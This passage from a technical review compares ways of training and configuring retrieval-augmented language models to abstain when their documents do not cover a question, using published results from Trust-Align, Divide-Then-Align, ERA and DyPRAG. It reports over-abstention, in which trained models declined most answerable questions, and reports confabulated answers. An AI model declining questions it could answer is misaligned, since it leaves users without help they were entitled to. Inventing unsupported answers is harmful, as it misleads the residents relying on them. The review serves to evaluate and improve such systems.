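- Remove the logical operators. The researchers tried this on covered questions, where average accuracy fell from 73.6% to 71.2%, but they don't report it for questions without evidence.
- Measure over-abstention. An exact search also fails when the council's page has "cohabits" and the model never thinks of that word.

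The last test matters most to a buyer, because the study reports accuracy on covered questions but not how many of them LogicalRAG declined.

### When the rankings disagree

On a large copy of Wikipedia, the two systems in *Rethinking Agentic RAG* were almost equally accurate on covered questions, at 71.7% for LogicalRAG and 71.6% for the hybrid. On smaller collections the hybrid scored 80.7% and LogicalRAG 78.4%, mostly because of MuSiQue, where the hybrid scored 66.2% and LogicalRAG 59.5%. So on MuSiQue the hybrid was better on covered questions but worse on uncovered ones.

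Rankings tend to agree when a change gives the model better evidence for deciding whether to answer. In DeclineCraft, supplying five retrieved passages instead of none raised both correct abstention and the share of answerable questions attempted in 33 of 40 configurations. Rankings tend to disagree when a change mainly makes the system answer more or less often, as the GPT-4o reranker did.

Thakur and colleagues recently let models request up to two more rounds of retrieval when the models judged the context insufficient. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 68.5% to 69.3% on average, but correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%. In one case, gpt-oss-120b correctly abstained on a question about a new creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after searching further, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. The researchers caution that extra rounds also add text, and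 that their prompt asked whether the context was sufficient, not whether to answer at all. Combining query rewriting with reranking also lowered correct abstention, in all 12 models tested.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on the coverage share *c*. If a change gains *g* percentage points of right answers on covered questions and loses *l* points of correct abstentions on uncovered ones, it increases the total number of questions handled correctly when

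$$c > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

| Change | Gain on covered questions | Loss on uncovered questions | Worthwhile when the coverage share is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra search rounds, average of 40 configurations | 0.8 | 10.0 | above 93% |
| Extra search rounds, GPT-5 mini | 3.0 | 17.6 | above 85% |
| Hybrid search instead of LogicalRAG, MuSiQue | 6.7 | 8.0 | above 54% |

The MuSiQue row uses accuracy on the smaller collection. All three thresholds give equal weight to right answers and correct abstentions, and would be higher for a council that considers a confabulation worse than a missing answer. With equal weights, the average system would benefit from extra search rounds if its documents covered 95% of residents' questions, but not if they covered 90%.

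## Comparing trained methods on unfamiliar data

A developer who can retrain a model can change when the model itself abstains, without having to rely on prompts, search design or a separate check. The simplest method is to fine-tune it on questions whose target answer is "I don't know". Joren and colleagues tried this by replacing some answers in a training set with "I don't know". In one version, they did so only where the context was insufficient. Their fine-tuned model still confabulated more often than it abstained.

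Most newer methods give the model two responses to each question, one preferred and one rejected. If the documents don't cover the question, the preferred response is an abstention and the rejected one is an invented answer. The usual procedure, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares the model in training, *π<sub>θ</sub>*, with a frozen copy of the model it started from, *π*<sub>ref</sub>. For a question *q*, supplied passages *D^r*, preferred response *y_c* and rejected response *y_r*, training reduces

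$$-\log \sigma\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid q,D^r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid q,D^r)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid q,D^r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid q,D^r)}\right]\right)$$

where *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *τ* is a fixed setting. Suppose training doubles the chance of an abstention and halves the chance of an invented grant rule. The bracket is then log 4, or about 1.39, and with *τ* = 0.5 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.41.

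The model can reduce this loss by checking the passages, by learning which kinds of question usually go unanswered in the training set, or by abstaining more often. Suppose 70% of the training questions are uncovered, and the model learns only to abstain at random 70% of the time. On a test with the same mix, its abstention precision and recall will both be 70%, which looks respectable. With a knowledge base that covers 80% of questions, recall will still be 70%, but precision will fall to 20%, and the model will decline 70% of the questions it should answer. Testing on data from elsewhere can expose this fault, which a test drawn from the training datasets would miss.

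### How Trust-Align builds its pairs

Song and colleagues built the training set for Trust-Align as follows:

1. They took about 10,000 questions from the training portions of ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5, favouring those that a model had rated hard to answer without looking something up.
2. For each question, they retrieved 100 documents and picked five that together supported as much of the reference answer as all 100.
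3. They recombined the documents into about 70,000 sets with different amounts of support. For unanswerable examples, they used documents similar to the useful ones that supported none of the answer.
4. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers from the supported claims, and software added the citations. When the documents supported nothing, the preferred response was a fixed refusal.
5. A fine-tuned Llama 2 7B answered all 70,000 examples and made errors on about 40,000. The researchers ranked these by severity and kept roughly the worst half as rejected responses, which left 19,000 pairs.

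The errors included 13,067 answers to unanswerable examples and 8,786 refusals of answerable ones, so the pairs penalise both faults.

The refusal examples are essential. Models trained without the unanswerable questions answered every question in ASQA, and the Trust-Score of Llama 3 8B fell from 69.23 to 59.03. The rejected responses matter less for abstention. Fine-tuning the same model on the preferred responses alone gave a refusal score of 66.06 on ASQA, compared with 65.49 for the full pairs. The pairs mainly improved its citations. Plain fine-tuning can therefore teach abstention, despite the disappointing result from Joren and colleagues.

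### Trust-Align on ExpertQA

For unfamiliar data, Song and colleagues used ExpertQA, a set of questions that need specialist knowledge and long answers. The supplied documents made 682 of its 2,169 questions answerable, or 31%. The last two columns below are counts worked out from the published rates:

| Model and method | Trust-Score | Answer rate | Answerable questions answered (of 682) | Unanswerable questions answered (of 1,487) |
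|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Trust-Align | 54.85 | 16.41% | 259 | 97 |
| Llama 3 8B, FRONT | 37.32 | 99.26% | 680 | 1,473 |
| GPT-4, prompt only | 54.69 | 72.20% | 614 | 952 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Trust-Align | 49.0 | 7.24% | 128 | 29 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompt only | 41.03 | 58.74% | 454 | 820 |

The small model trained with Trust-Align scores only 0.16 points higher than GPT-4, a model from 2023, but GPT-4 answered 355 more of the answerable questions and 855 more of the unanswerable ones. A council worried about invented rules would prefer the Trust-Align model, while a user who can check the answers might prefer GPT-4.

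The large lead over FRONT is also less informative than it looks, because FRONT trains models to cite their sources, not to abstain. Its model declined only 16 questions. The comparison confirms that training models to abstain makes them abstain, but it doesn't establish that Trust-Align's training method is better than other ways of teaching abstention.

Llama 3.2 3B had the strangest result. Training raised its Trust-Score by eight points, although its answer correctness fell from 33.5 to 11.72. The Trust-Score averages three parts, and one of them, the citation score, rose from 38.37 to 78.35. That increase added 13 points to the average, while the drop in answer correctness removed seven. The citation score covers only the questions a model answers, which fell from 1,274 to 157 after training, and a model that answers only when the evidence is obvious will probably cite it well.

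### Caution or over-abstention?

The trained models over-abstained according to the paper's labels. Llama 3 8B declined 423 of the 682 answerable questions (62%), and Llama 3.2 3B declined 554 (81%). Some of these refusals would be correct under the stricter sufficient-context rule, because the documents support only part of the answer. But Trust-Align trains models to answer such questions with whatever the documents support, so the refusals are errors by its standard.

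Llama 3 8B answered 38% of the answerable questions and 6.5% of the unanswerable ones, while Llama 3.2 3B answered 19% and 2%. A model that had only learned a refusal rate would abstain at random and answer both kinds equally often. These models can evidently tell them apart to some extent, but they require too much evidence before they answer.

Llama 3 8B was already cautious on familiar data. It answered 35% of the answerable questions in ELI5, which the models had trained on, and 38% of those in ExpertQA, which was unfamiliar. The two datasets are comparable because both have long answers split into three claims. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 37% on ELI5 to 19% on ExpertQA, which looks like a failure under distribution shift, but it was an outlier. Each of the other eight open models that the researchers trained answered at least 34% of ExpertQA's answerable questions.

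How training changes a model's answer rate also depends on the starting model. Given the same instruction to refuse when the documents were insufficient, the nine untrained models answered between 0.5% and 98% of ExpertQA questions. After training, they answered between 7% and 33%. The untrained Llama 3 8B had answered only 14 questions, so Trust-Align reduced over-abstention for that model.

The same trade-off appears in larger models. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the preferred responses raised its Trust-Score on ExpertQA from 51.24 to 53.82 but lowered its answer rate from 66% to 37% and its answer correctness from 42.62 to 28.85.

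### Divide-Then-Align

Trust-Align teaches a model to ignore what it remembers. Divide-Then-Align, the method from Sun and colleagues, teaches it to use its memory when the documents fail. Each of their four groups of questions gets its own kind of pair:

| Where the answer is | Preferred response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and memory | Right answer | "I don't know" |
| Memory only | Right answer | "I don't know"; a wrong answer prompted by the passages |
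| Documents only | Right answer | "I don't know"; wrong answers given with or without the passages |
| Neither | "I don't know" | Wrong answers given with or without the passages; the right answer |

The method combines DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response. It also trains the model to predict which of the four groups a question belongs to, though removing this prediction task made little difference.

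Sun and colleagues applied the method to models that other researchers had already trained to cope with irrelevant passages. One of these, built on Llama 2 7B, never abstained. On 3,000 test questions, Divide-Then-Align had these effects, which again follow from the published rates:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 1,386 | 1,257 |
| Correct abstentions | 0 | 667 |
| Over-abstentions | 0 | 414 |
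| Wrong or unsupported answers | 1,614 | 662 |

For most purposes, avoiding about 950 bad answers is worth losing about 130 right ones. The loss was larger where only the documents had the answer, with accuracy falling from 61.7% to 52.8%. On a model built on Llama 3 8B that already abstained a little, the method improved both abstention and right answers.

The researchers also removed parts of the training data to measure each part's effect. When they removed the questions that neither source could answer, the Llama 2 model stopped abstaining altogether, as the Trust-Align models had. When they instead removed all wrong answers from the rejected responses, it abstained on 38.5% of the questions it should have declined, down from 65.0% with the full data. Examples of "I don't know" were thus enough to teach the model to abstain, but contrasting them with wrong answers made it abstain much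 more often.

Another variant, relevant to anyone who wants answers only from the documents, treated a question as answerable only if the retrieved passages contained the answer, regardless of what the model remembered. Abstention on questions that neither the passages nor the model's memory covered rose to 77.3%. The variant's overall score was low, but it isn't a fair measure of strict grounding because the scoring still required answers from memory. However, accuracy on questions that only the documents covered fell to 41.7%, which a council would consider a loss under any scoring rule.

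All these results come from the test portions of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, the same three datasets that supplied the training questions. The results therefore can't rule out that the model learned patterns peculiar to those datasets. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that specialised subjects need further study.

### ERA's two estimates

*ERA* keeps the same four groups and preference pairs but changes how much each pair counts in training. It adds two small classifiers to the model. One uses the question and the passages, while the other uses the question alone. Each produces an amount of evidence *e_k* for every group *k*, which the method converts into a belief *b_k* and a leftover uncertainty *u*:

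$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{4}{S}, \qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{4}(e_k+1)$$

With no evidence, *S* is 4 and the uncertainty is 1. Suppose the classifier that uses the passages assigns evidence of 12 to "documents only" and 4 to "documents and memory". Then *S* is 20, the beliefs are 0.6 and 0.2, and the uncertainty is 0.2. In both groups the documents contain the answer, so the belief in "supported" is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.

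The method then measures how far the two classifiers disagree. If *m*⁺ is the belief in "supported" and *m*⁻ the belief in "unsupported", the conflict and the resulting weight on the pair are

$$\kappa = m^{+}_{\text{question}}\,m^{-}_{\text{passages}} + m^{-}_{\text{question}}\,m^{+}_{\text{passages}}, \qquad w = 1+\kappa\,(1-u_{\text{passages}})$$

If the question-only classifier assigns 0.1 to "supported" and 0.5 to "unsupported", the conflict is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The weight is 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.32, so the preference loss for this pair counts 32% more than usual.

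*ERA*'s description of this as a conflict between the model's memory and the documents is doubtful. "Supported" means that the retrieved passages contain the answer, and the question-only classifier has to predict this without any passages. It may partly learn which questions the retriever tends to miss in the training datasets, and that pattern may not hold on other datasets.

The paper compares the two methods on the three familiar datasets. "Answerable" here includes questions that only the model's memory can answer, and the over-abstention rates are approximate because they have to be calculated from the other figures:

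| Model and method | Answerable questions answered correctly | Abstains when neither source has the answer | Over-abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Divide-Then-Align | 43.6% | 47.6% | 14% |
| Qwen3 8B, ERA | 62.2% | 40.8% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Divide-Then-Align | 49.0% | 59.6% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ERA | 53.7% | 75.9% | 31% |

ERA has the higher overall score with both models. With Qwen, it answered far more questions correctly but was slightly worse at abstaining. With Llama, it improved on both measures but had a few more over-abstentions. The change in weighting doesn't reliably make a model more or less cautious.

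The same comparison includes methods that abstain when the model's confidence is low, but their published precision is inconsistent with their other reported rates. For Qwen judging its own answers at a threshold of 0.5, the reported precision is 93.1%, but the other figures imply that only about a quarter of the answers it gave were right. It is safer to compare only the two trained methods.

### A test on newer events

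*ERA* tests methods on unfamiliar data with Wiki Event, a dataset built from the events listed on Wikipedia's pages for the years 2010 to 2025. GPT-4o wrote the questions. Each question comes with ten passages: one gold passage, four near misses written by a language model, and five chosen at random.

With Qwen3 8B, ERA scored about twice as high as Divide-Then-Align on answer F1 and kept a high abstention F1. Divide-Then-Align declined most of the questions it should have, but also many it should have answered. The researchers conclude that it had memorised refusal patterns from its training data.

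That is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it. *ERA* set the share of "I don't know" examples in its training data to 0.7. If both methods were trained on that data, as a fair comparison requires, the high share alone can't explain why Divide-Then-Align over-abstained so much more. Divide-Then-Align may instead have had trouble finding answers in news articles after training on Wikipedia passages, in which case it was responding to the evidence but misreading it.

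Retraining with a different share of "I don't know" examples and repeating the test would help separate these explanations. If abstention on Wiki Event rises and falls with that share while the passages stay the same, the model has learned a rate of abstention. Sun and colleagues found a similar effect on familiar data, where training on far fewer of these examples made the model much better at answering questions that only one source covered. There is no reason to expect the effect to disappear on new data.

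Wiki Event is also more familiar to the models than it is meant to be. Many events since 2010 happened before the models finished training, so a model may remember the answers. Testing each model only on events after its training cut-off would show more clearly whether it can recognise missing evidence.

### When "out of distribution" doesn't involve abstention

*Dynamic Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation for Test-time Knowledge Enhancement* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term for a very different test. Its method, DyPRAG, writes retrieved documents into the model's weights instead of its prompt, using adapters, which are small sets of numbers that modify the existing weights. One weight matrix in Qwen2.5 1.5B has about 13.8 million numbers, but an adapter for it can have as few as 21,000.

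An earlier method trained a separate adapter for every document, which was slow and used a lot of storage. DyPRAG uses such adapters as training examples for a small network, which learns to produce an adapter directly from a document's embedding. For each question, the retriever finds the passages, the network turns them into adapters, and the model answers using those adapters. A combined version also puts the passages in the prompt.

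The researchers trained the network on documents for four question sets, including HotpotQA, and then tested it on two others. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need several facts. IIRC has questions about paragraphs that give only part of the necessary information, with the rest in linked articles. These are the F1 scores for Llama 3 8B:

| | IIRC | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 13.23 | 33.33 |
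| Ordinary RAG | 43.27 | 45.67 |
| DyPRAG, adapters only | 18.16 | 45.67 |
| DyPRAG, adapters and passages | 57.90 | 58.67 |

The combined version, whose prompt contained the ground-truth passages, did best. The test therefore shows that the network can produce useful adapters for documents from new datasets, at least when the model also has the right text to read. On IIRC, the adapters alone were a poor substitute for that text, adding only five points to the score of the model with no documents.

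The test can't show what the system does when evidence is missing, because "I don't know" and a confident made-up answer can both get an F1 of zero. On StrategyQA, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 1.00 without documents, far below the roughly 50 that guessing yes or no would score. It may have been abstaining or ignoring the required format, but the score doesn't show which.

IIRC would be a good test of partial coverage. A researcher could convert only the original paragraph into an adapter and allow the model to abstain or identify what was missing. The result would matter particularly for this method because the network produces an adapter from any passage, even one that is related to the question but does not answer it. If the retriever returned the savings limit for the wrong benefit, that figure would become part of the model's weights, and a prompt telling the model to use only the supplied text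 might no longer keep it out of the answer. A developer could reduce this risk by checking whether the passages were sufficient before converting them.

### Which results can be compared

These methods differ in what they count as correct and in where they were tested:

| Method | Training questions | Unfamiliar test | If only memory has the answer | Scores abstention on that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
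| Trust-Align | ASQA, QAMPARI, ELI5 | ExpertQA | Abstain | Yes |
| Divide-Then-Align | Natural Questions, TriviaQA, WebQuestions | Wiki Event, in *ERA* | Answer | Yes |
| ERA | Natural Questions, TriviaQA, WebQuestions | Wiki Event | Answer | Yes |
| DyPRAG | Four sets, including HotpotQA | IIRC, StrategyQA | No rule | No |

Divide-Then-Align and ERA are the only methods that can be ranked against each other, because they share training data, tests and a rule about answering from memory. The evidence favours ERA, but it comes from ERA's developers, who tested models with about 8 billion parameters. Trust-Align can't be ranked with them because it uses a different rule about memory, and a model could improve under one rule by getting worse under the other.

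A direct comparison would train copies of the same untrained model, one with each method, using the same questions and the same rule about memory. It would then test each copy on documents from a new subject, asking every question once with the gold passage and once with only near misses. A model that checks the evidence should answer when given the gold passage and abstain when given only near misses. A model that has learned a refusal rate, or which questions sound unanswerable, will tend to respond the same way both times.
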